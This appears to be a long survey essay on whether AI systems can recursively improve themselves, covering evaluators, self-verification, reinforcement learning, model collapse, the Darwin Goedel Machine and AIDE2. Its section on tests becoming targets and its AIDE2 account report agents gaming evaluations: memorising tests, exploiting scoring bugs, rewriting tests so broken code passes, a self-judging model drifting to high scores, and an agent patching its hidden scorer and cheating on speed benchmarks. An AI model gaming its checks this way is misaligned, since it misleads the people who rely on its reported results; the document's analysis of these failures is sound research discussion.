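A search engine's ranking can't show whether a method works, because a page about a faster way to train language models fits the query just as well if the method fails. Links from other pages are better evidence, because people tend to link to things that work. But people also link to methods because they came first, are easy to install or come from a famous laboratory. And a change the system has just proposed has no links yet.

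A published modification can fail to improve a model when it is tested again. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested many published modifications of the Transformer in the same code and under the same training conditions. Most made no meaningful difference, and many of those that did were minor changes or had come from the code base the group was using. Searching a perfect index of the original papers would have found all the modifications but not shown which ones to adopt.

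### How good the evaluator has to be

Suppose a system proposes changes to its own training method and 10% of them are improvements. If it makes 20 proposals, the chance that at least one is an improvement is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, and a perfect evaluator would find it. Without an evaluator, the system has to pick at random, and its chance of picking an improvement stays at 10% however many proposals it makes.

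Suppose that 10 out of 100 proposals are right, and that the evaluator accepts 90% of the right ones but also 20% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 9 right proposals and 18 wrong ones, so only a third of the proposals it accepts are right. If each right change makes the system 1% better and each wrong one makes it 1% worse, a system that adopts everything this evaluator accepts will get worse.

The problem gets worse as improvements become rarer, which is likely once researchers have found the easy ones. If only 1% of proposals are right, about 4% of those the same evaluator accepts will be right. To raise that to 90%, it would have to accept only about one in a thousand of the wrong proposals. Combining several checks helps a lot if they make independent mistakes. In the original example, two such checks raise the share of accepted proposals that are right from a third to 69%, and three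 raise it to 91%. But three models that learned from the same text will probably share some of their mistakes.

Records of past research can be used to train a rough evaluator of new ideas. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen, Chenglei Si and colleagues trained a language model on the outcomes of past AI research to predict which of two ideas would do better on a benchmark, and gave it a tool to search the literature. It was right on 77% of 1,585 pairs from papers published after the underlying model's training data ended. On a smaller set of ideas about language processing, it was right 64% of the time, while human experts were right 49% of the time. Ordinary models with the same search tool also did no better than chance.

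This is good evidence for the defender's reply that judging a proposal can mean looking up what happened to similar ones. If we treat 77% as both the share of good proposals that such an evaluator accepts and the share of bad ones that it rejects, the share of good proposals would rise from 10% among all proposals to 27% among those it accepts. A laboratory could use the evaluator to decide which experiments to run first, but adopting the proposals without running any experiments would be rash.

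### Checking one's own answers

A model might also act as its own evaluator. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave a formal measure of how much this can achieve. Let f(y | x) be the probability that a model f gives answer y to question x. A second model g, which may be the same one, assigns each answer a score u_g(x, y). A function w turns the scores into weights, in the simplest case 1 for answers that pass and 0 for the rest. The filtered generator is then

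f_g(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) × w(u_g(x, y))

and the generation-verification gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f_g) − J(f)

where J is the average true quality of the answers. In the example above, filtering raised the share of right proposals from 10% to 33%, so the gap is 23 percentage points. Training the model on its filtered answers can make this gain permanent, apart from whatever the training fails to reproduce.

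Song and colleagues measured the gap in open models with up to 72 billion weights by sampling 128 answers to each question and having the model check each answer once. Newer models have replaced these, so the figures are dated, but the differences between tasks are still informative. On trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model was right 41% of the time and its gap was between −0.05 and 0.28 points. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't tell that its answer is wrong. A search engine would be a good evaluator here because it could look up the answer.

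On small sudoku puzzles, by contrast, checking is much easier than solving. The same model solved 8.8% of them and had a gap of 17 points. But a version with 7 billion weights had no gap, apparently because it could not follow the rules well enough to check a grid. Combining different kinds of check also helped. Three ways of asking the largest model for a verdict each gave a gap of between 2.1 and 2.5 points, and requiring an answer to pass all three gave a gap of 3.7 points.

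Repeating the process soon stopped working. On school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate in small and large models. The answers also became less varied, perhaps because the models rejected correct answers that they rarely gave. Some of the first round's gain came from the smaller models learning to put their answers in the required format, rather than from better mathematics. In a separate test, Song and colleagues kept the verifier fixed and made the generator stronger, and the gap shrank because the remaining errors were harder to spot. An evaluator that works well for one model may therefore be inadequate for the next.

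### Sharpening

It may seem odd that a model can improve at all by checking itself, since no new information comes in. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain it as sharpening, which means shifting probability towards answers that the model already rates highly. A sharpened model gives approximately

answer(x) = the y that maximises r(y | x)

where r is a score that the model computes for itself. The simplest choice for r is the logarithm of the probability that the original model assigns to the whole answer.

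A language model produces an answer one token at a time, and choosing the most likely token at each step does not always produce the most likely whole answer. Finding the most likely answer can take an enormous search, but computing the probability of a given answer is easy. The model can therefore sample 50 answers and keep the one it assigns the highest probability, which often works better than taking the most likely token at each step. Further training on the chosen answers makes the gain last. This is consistent with the information bound on closed programs, because the extra computation brings out what the weights already implied.

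Sharpening works only if the answers a model rates highly tend to be right. With ordinary sampling, the original model must also produce good answers often enough. If it produces one in a million tries, 50 samples will almost certainly miss it. Huang and colleagues prove that a method that deliberately explores can sometimes succeed even when the original model rarely produces good answers. Exploration doesn't help when the model rates wrong answers highly, because it would find those just as readily.

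Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improving AI and report that researchers have largely stopped relying on models' unaided self-criticism. Almost all the newer systems they reviewed check drafts against something outside the model, such as a solver, a retrieved document or the result of running code. In one study of literary translation, covering nine models and seven language pairs, revision improved fluency and style much more reliably than faithfulness to the original.

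### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Much of AI models' progress in mathematics and programming has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model writes a group of answers to a problem, a program checks each one, and the training procedure makes the correct answers more likely. Researchers dispute whether this teaches new abilities or only sharpens existing ones. If it only sharpens existing ones, self-improvement by this route would stop once the model reliably did everything it could already do occasionally.

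Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. The trained models beat their base models with one try, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. In one run, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On problems from AIME, an American school competition, the base model could solve nearly everything the trained model could.

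A model that makes hundreds of attempts might get some answers right by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found a correct derivation for five of the six they could judge. They also found that training on worked answers from a stronger model raised the success rate at every number of attempts, so the base model's limits were not fixed. They left open whether reinforcement learning could also extend those limits with more computing power, better exploration or tasks with many rounds of interaction.

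Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give a simple reason why the method can stall. In a common version, the training signal for answer i is

A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / (spread of rewards in the group)

with a tiny constant added to the spread to avoid dividing by zero. If every answer in the group is wrong, every reward is zero, every A_i is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The hardest problems are the ones most likely to produce such groups. Cai and colleagues had a teacher model write out solutions to about 20 problems in each of three rounds, trained on these first and then applied reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning left it 0.5 points below them. But some of the improvement came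 from the teacher, which a system improving itself alone would not have.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that sharpening can itself create new abilities. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves a five-step problem 0.24% of the time (0.3^5). If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model solves the problem 17% of the time. To test this, they trained models only on single operations in four unfamiliar algebraic systems, then gave them problems with two to five operations. Success on the longer problems closely followed the product of the success rates on the single steps. Some individual skills got worse because the training rewarded average performance.

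The five-step example is less decisive than they suggest. They treat a 0.24% success rate as inability, but a model with that rate has about a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 tries, so Yue and colleagues could say it already had the ability. Longer tasks support the argument much better. Over 20 steps, increasing the success rate of each step from 30% to 90% raises the chance of completing the task from one in 29 billion to about one in eight. At the lower rate, no feasible number of tries would have revealed the ability. Research projects have far more than 20 steps, so greater reliability alone could make new projects possible.

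Experiments on combining skills give mixed results. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after training on single problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a number puzzle and found that models could handle larger puzzles and solution structures absent from training, though some lopsided structures remained difficult. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning greatly improved models' separate mathematical skills, but the models only sometimes combined them. Where a problem needed a new strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero.

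Zhang, Lu and colleagues still described the question as open in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026). They studied a small model after reinforcement learning had raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Sharpening the base model without training brought no consistent gain on these problems. They then let the base model write the answers but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different tokens. This affected only about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model start with "Alright" recovered 35%.

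So the base model could already write most of a good solution, but reinforcement learning improved a few decisions that determined its direction. With 256 tries, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, which fits the finding that training reduces variety. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a small experiment from November, found the same pattern in a model with 14 billion weights. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points, but the base model solved more problems in 64 tries.

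On balance, sharpening explains much of what reinforcement learning does to small models over short runs, but the method can do more than sharpen. AlphaZero began with random weights and surely gained abilities by playing itself. The experiments on language models mostly used open models with at most 32 billion weights, far from the systems that settled open mathematical problems in 2026. Nobody outside the laboratories can check whether those systems' base models would have found the same proofs in a million tries. Either way, the training needs a check on the answers. *SARL* (2026) points out that this requirement is a bottleneck in fields where the correct answer is ambiguous.

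### Training on unchecked output

A model can get worse if it trains on its own output without any such check. A simple example is to draw 100 numbers from a bell curve, fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, draw 100 numbers from the new curve, and repeat. Each fit underestimates the variance by 1% on average, so after 100 rounds the expected variance is 37% of the original. Unusual values disappear first, and later rounds can't recover them because each new curve is fitted only to numbers drawn from the previous one.

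Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse in a 2024 article in *Nature*. They fine-tuned a language model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new training set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated this for several generations. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in every generation's training set, the models deteriorated only slightly.

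In the same year Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that the result depends on throwing the old data away. They compared replacing the training set in each generation with adding the new output to everything collected so far. For linear regression they could calculate the difference. If E is the error after the first generation, then after n generations

error when replacing = n × E

error when accumulating = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E, which stays below 1.65 × E

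The first error grows without limit, but the second levels off because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the data. Experiments with small language models and with models of images and molecules showed the same contrast.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the language models were tiny and nobody filtered their output. Developers today keep human text and can discard answers that fail a check. But the results do suggest that the written record can keep a self-improvement loop from drifting away from what people already know, even if it can't show whether a new proposal works. A reliable evaluator can do this instead, as the rules of chess did for AlphaZero. A self-improving system seems to need at least one of the two, so in fields without a reliable evaluator it would have to rely on the record.

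### Proofs, programs and training runs

How far a system can check itself depends mostly on its field.

| Proposal | Evaluator | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Proof checker | Whether the formal statement says what people meant |
| Computer program | Unit tests, which run it on chosen inputs | How it behaves on other inputs |
| Training method | Training run, scored on text held back from training | Whether the gain persists in larger models |
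| Drug | Clinical trial | Whether it helps other kinds of patient |

A computer can often finish the checks in the first two rows in seconds or minutes, and the system needs nothing from the outside world. Chen, Wang and Qu found that training on self-generated data works where answers can be checked this way and deteriorates where they can't. Researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement where the evaluator is more reliable.

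AI research is partly in the second row and partly in the third. Unit tests and a stopwatch can show that a new implementation gives the same results faster, but finding out whether a new training method is better takes an experiment. The blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes one of the simplest systems that can run such experiments, Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch. An agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains it for a few minutes, and keeps the change only if the error on held-back text falls. After about 700 experiments, it had found about 20 changes that also worked in larger runs. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

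The agent had presumably learned a great deal about training from the written record, yet only about 3% of its experiments led to a lasting change. It still had to run the other 97%, because it could not have predicted which ones would fail.

### When the test becomes the target

Any evaluator only approximates what its designers want, and a large enough search will find cases where the two differ. In an early example, a EURISKO rule added its own name to other rules' discoveries. A modern agent can memorise the visible tests, exploit a bug in the scoring program or rewrite a test so that broken code passes. The agent need not intend to deceive anyone, because a process that keeps whatever scores highest will keep a change that exploits a loophole as readily as a real improvement.

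Chance alone can produce false improvements. If an agent tries 700 useless changes and each has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement, about 35 will pass. Autoresearch found fewer changes than that, so it matters that its changes also worked in larger runs. Song and colleagues saw a related effect in knockout tournaments between a model's answers. Later rounds usually brought smaller gains because more of the surviving answers exploited the verifier's mistakes.

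Testing the winners on hidden problems helps, but each time developers use the hidden scores to choose between versions, the choice reveals something about those problems. Developers therefore need new hidden problems after enough rounds. Letting the system improve its own evaluator is riskier still. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) mentions Meta-Rewarding, a method in which a model also judges its own judgements, and reports that the judge gradually drifted towards giving high scores. For this reason, developers usually put the evaluator where the system can't edit it, and Wen lists independent validation among the central constraints on the field.

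### What records can't settle

Comparing two methods by reading the results of past experiments can mislead, because people choose which method to use, and the reasons for their choice can affect the result. This is a problem for a defender of the affirmative view who argues that a system could often compare methods this way because the record already contains the results of millions of experiments. In the table's invented example, a search system has found 200 training runs and counted how many reached a target score.

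| Computing budget | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Small | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All runs | 42 of 100 (42%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |

A does better than B with a large budget and also with a small one. B looks much better over all the runs only because well-funded laboratories happened to prefer it. Statisticians call the budget a confounder because it influences both the choice of method and the outcome.

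If the record includes the budgets, a careful system can separate the two groups and correct the mistake. If laboratories keep their budgets secret, the system has only the bottom row, and more runs of the same kind would make it more confident in the wrong answer. Even with the budgets, A's apparent advantage could come from something nobody recorded, such as how long the engineers spent adjusting the settings. An experimenter can avoid both problems by tossing a coin to choose the method for each run, so that neither budget nor skill is systematically related to the method. Detecting a ten-point difference reliably would take about 400 runs of each method.

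In AI research, some apparent improvements have shrunk or disappeared when the older method was adjusted as carefully as the new one. In 2017 Gábor Melis and colleagues at DeepMind adjusted the settings of several language model designs, using the same thorough, automatic procedure for each. An older standard design then beat newer ones that had been reported to surpass it. In 2025 a Stanford group that included Tengyu Ma and Percy Liang compared ten optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. Published papers had claimed that some were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. When the group carefully adjusted the settings of every optimiser, including AdamW, the advantage shrank, to only about 1.1 times for the largest models tested, which had 1.2 billion weights. Many of the earlier papers had compared a well-adjusted new method with a poorly adjusted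 old one.

### Whether experiments are only more data

Once somebody has run an experiment, a search system can index the result like any other data, so access to experiments might seem only to give the system a larger corpus. The written record can also teach a system how to experiment. In 2023 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind showed that agents that had only watched an expert intervene in simple environments could then use interventions to work out the causes in new ones.

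But having a large archive is different from being able to add to it on demand. Suppose two systems have the same archive, but only one can start training runs. If both propose a change that nobody has tried, the system that can't start runs has to wait until somebody happens to try it, and the result may then be confounded as before. The other can choose and run the comparison that would show whether the change is an improvement. So experimenting is an ability beyond organising information, even though its results are information. When people run the experiments for a search system, they are supplying the evaluator.

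In AI research, the further ability needed to tell an improvement from a mistake is fairly simple. The system has to run code, measure the result and keep a record, which software can already do, although the computing time may be very expensive. Search companies have long run such tests. Google has reported running hundreds of thousands a year on its search engine, including trials on live traffic, and adopting a few thousand changes after them. Google's index covers much of what people have written about search, but the company still has to try a new ranking rule to find out whether it is better.

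## What it means for a system to change its own design

After a test shows that a proposal works, someone or something still has to implement it. The fourth premise of the affirmative case is that the system can do this, either in itself or in its successor. A search engine's index may hold a page that describes a better ranking rule and gives the code for it, but the engine will keep using the old rule until somebody edits the program.

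It is not hard for a program to change itself. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code each time they spread, so that antivirus software fails to recognise them. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, give such viruses as an example of the lowest level on Yampolskiy's scale, where a program changes itself without necessarily performing better. An AI agent that can edit files and run programs can change its own scaffold within seconds. It is harder to say which parts a system must change to get better at finding the next improvement.

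### Six things a system can change

The table starts with a single answer and moves towards the process that produces new versions of the system.

| What changes | Example | What usually stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Writing 50 answers and keeping the best | Everything, once the session ends |
| Memory | Saving a note on why an attempt failed | The model that reads the note |
| Scaffold | Adding a tool that edits one line instead of rewriting the file | The model |
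| Weights | Training on answers that passed a check | The training method |
| Training procedure | Replacing the rule that adjusts the weights | The process that looks for better rules |
| Procedure that proposes changes | Rewriting the agent that designs new versions | The tests that new versions must pass |

Better output alone is not self-improvement, because it leaves no lasting change in the system. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes spending more computation on an answer from changing the state of the system.

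Changing an agent's memory can involve organising information. Zhou and colleagues describe A-MEM, which turns an agent's records into structured notes and revises the links between them, and ReasoningBank, which extracts strategies from the agent's successes and failures. They also describe SEAL, in which a model writes its own training material and updates its weights by training on it. The updated model's performance serves as a reward, which teaches the model to write better material.

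A change further down the table is not always more powerful. SEAL changes only weights, but those weights also determine what the model proposes next. A note that short training runs give misleading results is only an entry in memory, yet it could improve every later experiment, while a new training procedure that helps only with recognising birds would improve none of them. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a review of self-improving robots, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore ask who uses a change next and what that use improves.

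A search engine that learns from clicks belongs in the middle of the table. If people who type a certain query keep skipping the top result and clicking the third, the engine moves the third result up. In an American antitrust trial in 2023, the Google executive Pandu Nayak testified that Navboost, one of the company's ranking systems, used 13 months of clicks. An engine that stores click counts changes its memory, and one that trains a ranking model on clicks changes its weights.

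A search engine that uses clicks to adjust its rankings is improving itself. The process even forms a weak feedback loop, since better results attract more users, whose clicks provide more evidence for the next adjustment. But engineers wrote the rule that turns clicks into rankings, and the clicks can't change it. People also click the top result partly because it is at the top, so a poorly designed rule would reinforce the engine's mistakes.

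### Criteria for recursive self-design

Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, offer a way to separate this kind of learning from a system that redesigns itself. They use the label MetaAI for a pattern in which people build an initial system and AI then expands it. They call the process recursive self-design if it meets four criteria:

1. There is a target AI system whose code, tools, prompts, memory or workflow can change and is open to inspection.
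2. An AI-driven process proposes the changes. Random alterations and patches written by people don't count.
3. Tests on an outside task influence which changes survive.
4. The surviving versions can serve as the starting point for later rounds.

They contrast this with ordinary optimisation, in which only the settings x change while the space of possible designs D stays the same:

D(next) = D(now), and x(next) = Ω(x(now); D)

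In recursive self-design, the design S of the system itself changes in response to test results R, within limits C that people have set:

S(next) = Ψ(S(now), R, C)

The engine that learns from clicks fits the first pair of equations. It has a target that engineers can inspect, feedback from users and a new starting point each day, but it fails the second criterion because a fixed formula makes the adjustments.

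Meeting all four criteria would not make a system recursive in the sense used here. The fourth requires only that each version start from an earlier one. Carmakers base each year's design on the previous year's, but a better car does not make them better at designing cars. Li and colleagues treat recursive self-improvement as a broader category than self-design. Their criteria are more useful for describing how a system works than for showing that its improvements help produce further ones.

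### Fixed weights and a growing memory

The hardest case to classify is a model whose weights never change but which saves what it learns and keeps its notes well organised. This is probably the closest a system could come to improving itself by organising information alone.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) count the accumulation of papers, proofs, software tools and stored notes as one route to recursive self-improvement. They compare it with cultural evolution, and compare changes to an AI system's code and hardware with genetic evolution. Any record that saves effort later contributes to the cultural route. People went from stone tools to computers this way with much the same brains, so an AI system might also improve a great deal while its model stays fixed.

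The comparison supports memory-only improvement less than it first seems to. Genewein and colleagues include training the next generation of models on the accumulated material, which changes the weights. Many of their examples, such as simulators and software tools, also do work that reading a document can't do. And they say that a system's design affects how intelligent it could become even with ideal data and unlimited computing power, so they don't claim that memory could replace every improvement in design.

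In his debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that culture had given human brains better material to work with but had not changed the brain's own algorithms. On this view, a model with a growing memory is like a scientist with a growing library, who gets more done but still makes discoveries with the same brain.

Fixed weights may not severely limit how much a system can improve. An ordinary computer's circuits stay the same, but the programs in its memory can improve enormously. In 2023 the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans showed that a fixed language model could simulate a universal Turing machine when connected to a memory it could read and write, so such a system could in principle carry out any computation.

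The contents of a system's memory may matter more than its size. Dyson distinguishes between numbers that mean things and numbers that do things, and a memory can hold either. If it holds programs that the system runs, a change to memory can amount to a change of scaffold, and the model may need to do less and less of the work itself, though it won't necessarily find useful programs to store. If the memory holds only notes or a search index, these can help only as far as the fixed model can understand and apply them.

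### Two controls that could settle it

As with human culture, whether the system changes its own design depends partly on whether "the system" includes its library. But experiments could show whether the notes make the system better at improving itself.

Luo and colleagues distinguish three roles, using the example of a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp. The learner is the robot, which acquires the skill. The learning procedure determines which attempts to collect, how to judge them and how to train on them. The improver, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another AI system, revises that procedure. If the robot gets better at grasping while the procedure stays the same, the improvement is not recursive.

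For recursion, they require two further results. In words, these are:

R1: the improver with its new knowledge teaches better than the same improver with its old knowledge.

(R2) A successor that the improver designs using its new knowledge teaches better than both the improver and a successor designed using only the old knowledge.

Each comparison uses failures the improver has never seen, learners that start identical, and equal budgets. The frozen-knowledge control withholds what the improver has learned and leaves everything else in place.

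Suppose a model with fixed weights spends a year repairing faulty training procedures and keeping notes. Researchers then give it 100 new faults to repair. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Version | Faults repaired |
|---|---|
| Improver with its notes from the start of the year | 40 |
| Same improver with all its notes | 55 |
| Successor designed with only the old notes | 57 |
| Successor designed with all the notes | 64 |

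The rise from 40 to 55 would satisfy R1. Since 64 is more than both 55 and 57, the system would also satisfy R2, and a memory-only system would have taken a recursive step. If both successors had repaired 64, the year's notes would have added nothing to the redesign, which would be due to the fixed model, as Yudkowsky's account suggests.

The fixed-improver control uses the original improver throughout but lets everything else change. If a system whose improver also changes does better, then changing the improver helped. This control doesn't identify which piece of knowledge made the difference, but researchers can use it even when the knowledge is spread through the weights. Knowledge stored as notes in a file is much easier to test, because researchers can restore an earlier copy.

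The controls would show whether memory can support a recursive step, but not how many steps it can support. Yudkowsky could accept a positive result and still expect the gains to run out, since a fixed model can benefit from more notes only up to a point. Luo and colleagues found no robot study that had isolated a gain from recursion.

Researchers often classify systems by their parts instead. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that use skill files, which are written instructions for a kind of task. Many such agents rewrite these files after seeing how a task went. *MetaSkill-Evolve* classes this as non-recursive because the procedure for rewriting the files stays fixed. This classification is a sensible first guess, but a skill file about debugging might also help an agent debug its next version. Only a comparison like the ones above would show whether it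 does.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine changes its code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues built a system that replaces the proof with a test, which they describe in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). It begins with a simple coding agent, made up of a language model with fixed weights, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Li and colleagues summarise how each round works:

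1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. The parent studies the records of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes a new feature or a change to its workflow.
3. It edits its own code to produce a child.
4. The child attempts a set of programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it goes into the archive.

The agents in *Darwin Gödel Machine* could change their tools, prompts and workflow. The language model stayed the same, as did the tests, the rules for keeping agents in the archive and the method of choosing parents. The paper leaves changes to the archive and parent selection for future work.

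After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features were ordinary. Agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace a single passage, to retry when a fix was empty, and to write several fixes and choose among them. The details mattered, since two agents that both tried to make editing more precise scored 23.3% and 40.5%.

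The underlying models are well out of date, so the comparisons between versions of the system are more interesting than the scores. The Polyglot figures in the next table come from a smaller set of 50 exercises.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any changes | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| A fixed agent proposes every change | 39% | 28% |
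| Parent chosen greedily | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive of earlier agents | 23% | 14% |

In the fixed-improver control, a fixed agent proposes every change. This version achieved roughly 60% of the full system's gain on each benchmark, which suggests that the rest came from letting improved agents propose changes. This is the best evidence here that improved versions were better improvers, though such runs are expensive and their results vary a lot by chance.

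The result is plausible because an agent that gets better at repairing other people's code should also get better at editing its own. Even so, only 51.3% of the agents produced during the SWE-bench run could still edit code properly. The figure was 32.5% in each of two variants, one with a fixed proposer and one without the archive.

The archive mattered at least as much as self-editing. An agent with a mediocre score may contain an idea that becomes useful only after several more changes, and a system that always builds on the current leader will probably miss it. The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that addresses this by evaluating whole family lines of agents, since an agent can perform well without producing good descendants.

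Zhang and colleagues tested the best agents on tasks that weren't used to develop them. The best agent from the SWE-bench run raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, nearly as much as developing an agent on Polyglot itself. The best agent from the Polyglot run raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%. Some of the improvements were therefore general, but both tests involved programming.

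### AIDE²

AIDE², from the company Weco, applies a similar method to agents that do AI research. The newsletter The Innermost Loop, in *Welcome to July 15, 2026*, reported Weco's announcement as the first experimental evidence of consistent recursive self-improvement. The full paper, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), came out in September and supports a more limited claim.

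The system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, within a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code and tests the new version. The research agent gets scores from public data while it works, but the outer loop scores it on hidden data. A rewrite becomes the new starting point only if its average score on the hidden data is the best so far.

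All of the research agent's code could change, including how it chose what to work on, what it remembered and which result it submitted. The language models stayed fixed (Gemini 3 Flash in the inner loop and Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer one), as did the tasks, the budgets and the rule for accepting rewrites. The agent in the outer loop, a commercial product that Weco's engineers had developed over two years, also stayed fixed.

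In the main run, the improver never changed, because each accepted rewrite became the code that the outer agent edited next and never replaced the outer agent itself. The run shows that an agent can keep improving a separate research agent, which is impressive but doesn't by itself show that improvements made further improvements easier.

Over eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, of which seven set a new best score. The average hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the engineers' own agent, which scored 0.749. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites, respectively.

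Some of the changes that seemed most important concerned search and memory. The original agent always built on its best result so far, so nearly all its attempts descended from one early idea. The final version, number 85, divided its effort among five general strategies, such as making cautious changes or combining several methods. It favoured strategies that had done well but gave a bonus to those it had tried less. Every fifth step, it also took the best result and developed it under a different strategy.

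The original agent included its whole history in every prompt. Version 85 uses a short summary of recent work and, if at least 15% of its programs fail, includes up to three of the most common error messages. Its prompts were typically about seven times shorter than the original agent's on one benchmark and about 50 times shorter on two others. This supports the affirmative case, because much of the change consisted of organising information better. It also suggests that a larger memory can be worse than a well-chosen one. But Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which changes caused the improvement. They found that at least one addition, a rule meant to ignore lucky scores, never affected which result the agent chose.

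The hidden scoring program for one task crashed on every test if a single test failed. Version 85 contained a patch to prevent this, which could account for some of the higher score on that task. The patch was helpful, but it also shows how hard it is to keep a system from affecting its own evaluation.

Tests on other benchmarks avoid this problem. Srikanth and colleagues used programming contests, machine-learning competitions, research code and a weather-forecasting program, none of which had influenced the selection of rewrites. Version 85 matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four. On the weather task, which differed most from the original ones, versions 47 and 85 found almost the same improvement in every run. But version 47 did better than version 85 on two of the benchmarks.

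They also measured how often the agents sped up a small piece of code when it ran alone but not when it ran inside a larger program. This form of cheating fell from 55% of cases for the original to 32% for version 85, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent. The July newsletter had given figures of 63% and 34%.

Finally, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test, which comes closest to the question of recursion. They put version 47 in the outer loop and compared it with the engineers' agent. Each started with the same research agent and had three runs of 50 steps to improve it. Version 47 finished with an average of 0.780 and the engineers' agent with 0.782. Version 47 seemed to reach this level sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied too much to draw a conclusion.

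This result is weaker because one of the three kinds of task used to select the rewrites was improving the scaffolds of AI agents. Version 47 had already been selected partly for the skill that the ignition test measured. But it was compared with a much stronger improver than the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine were, since the fixed proposer there was a basic agent with two tools. It may be fairly easy to turn a crude improver into a decent one and much harder to surpass one that engineers have refined for years.

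Other systems make the proposer editable. In Hyperagents, one agent carries out tasks and another proposes improvements, and the system can rewrite both. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that this approach produced gains in several domains. This design removes one fixed part of the system, but showing that the rewritten proposer is better still requires a controlled comparison.

### Changing how models learn

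The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² changed only scaffolds. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI4AI-Bench* that lasting recursive improvement will have to come mainly from training algorithms. Hardware limits how fast code can run, and the supply of human-written training text is finite, whereas a better training algorithm benefits every later training run, including the one that produces the next agent.

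To test whether agents can improve such algorithms, the researchers gave agents ten research projects, each with a different kind of training or model-editing method. An agent had four hours with one powerful chip to rewrite the code. It could check its ideas with a quick, rough test but never saw the final test. The researchers then ran the rewritten code from the beginning, for up to 12 hours where training was involved, and measured the resulting model.

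A score of 0.1 means that the new code did as well as the original. Above that,

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (share of the distance from the original result to the optimum)

The average score across 290 attempts was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. These low scores make the agents look worse than they were, because the optimum they are measured against is often impossible to reach. For one task, a language model would have to predict every word of a set of Wikipedia articles with certainty. The finding that 124 attempts, or 43%, scored below the original code is easier to interpret.

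Chi and colleagues also had a language model classify what each submission changed. Of 263 submissions, 141 altered only how the training ran, for example its length or settings, and these averaged 0.126. The other 122 changed how the model learned, for example the quantity it was trained to minimise or the rule for updating its weights, and these averaged 0.226.

Stronger systems changed the learning method more often, and the comparison wasn't randomised, so the gap doesn't show how much a weaker system would gain by doing the same. Asking the models to reason for longer raised the share of submissions that changed the learning method from 8% at the lowest setting to 64% at the highest, and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196. The agents were often able to attempt deeper changes but didn't do so by default.

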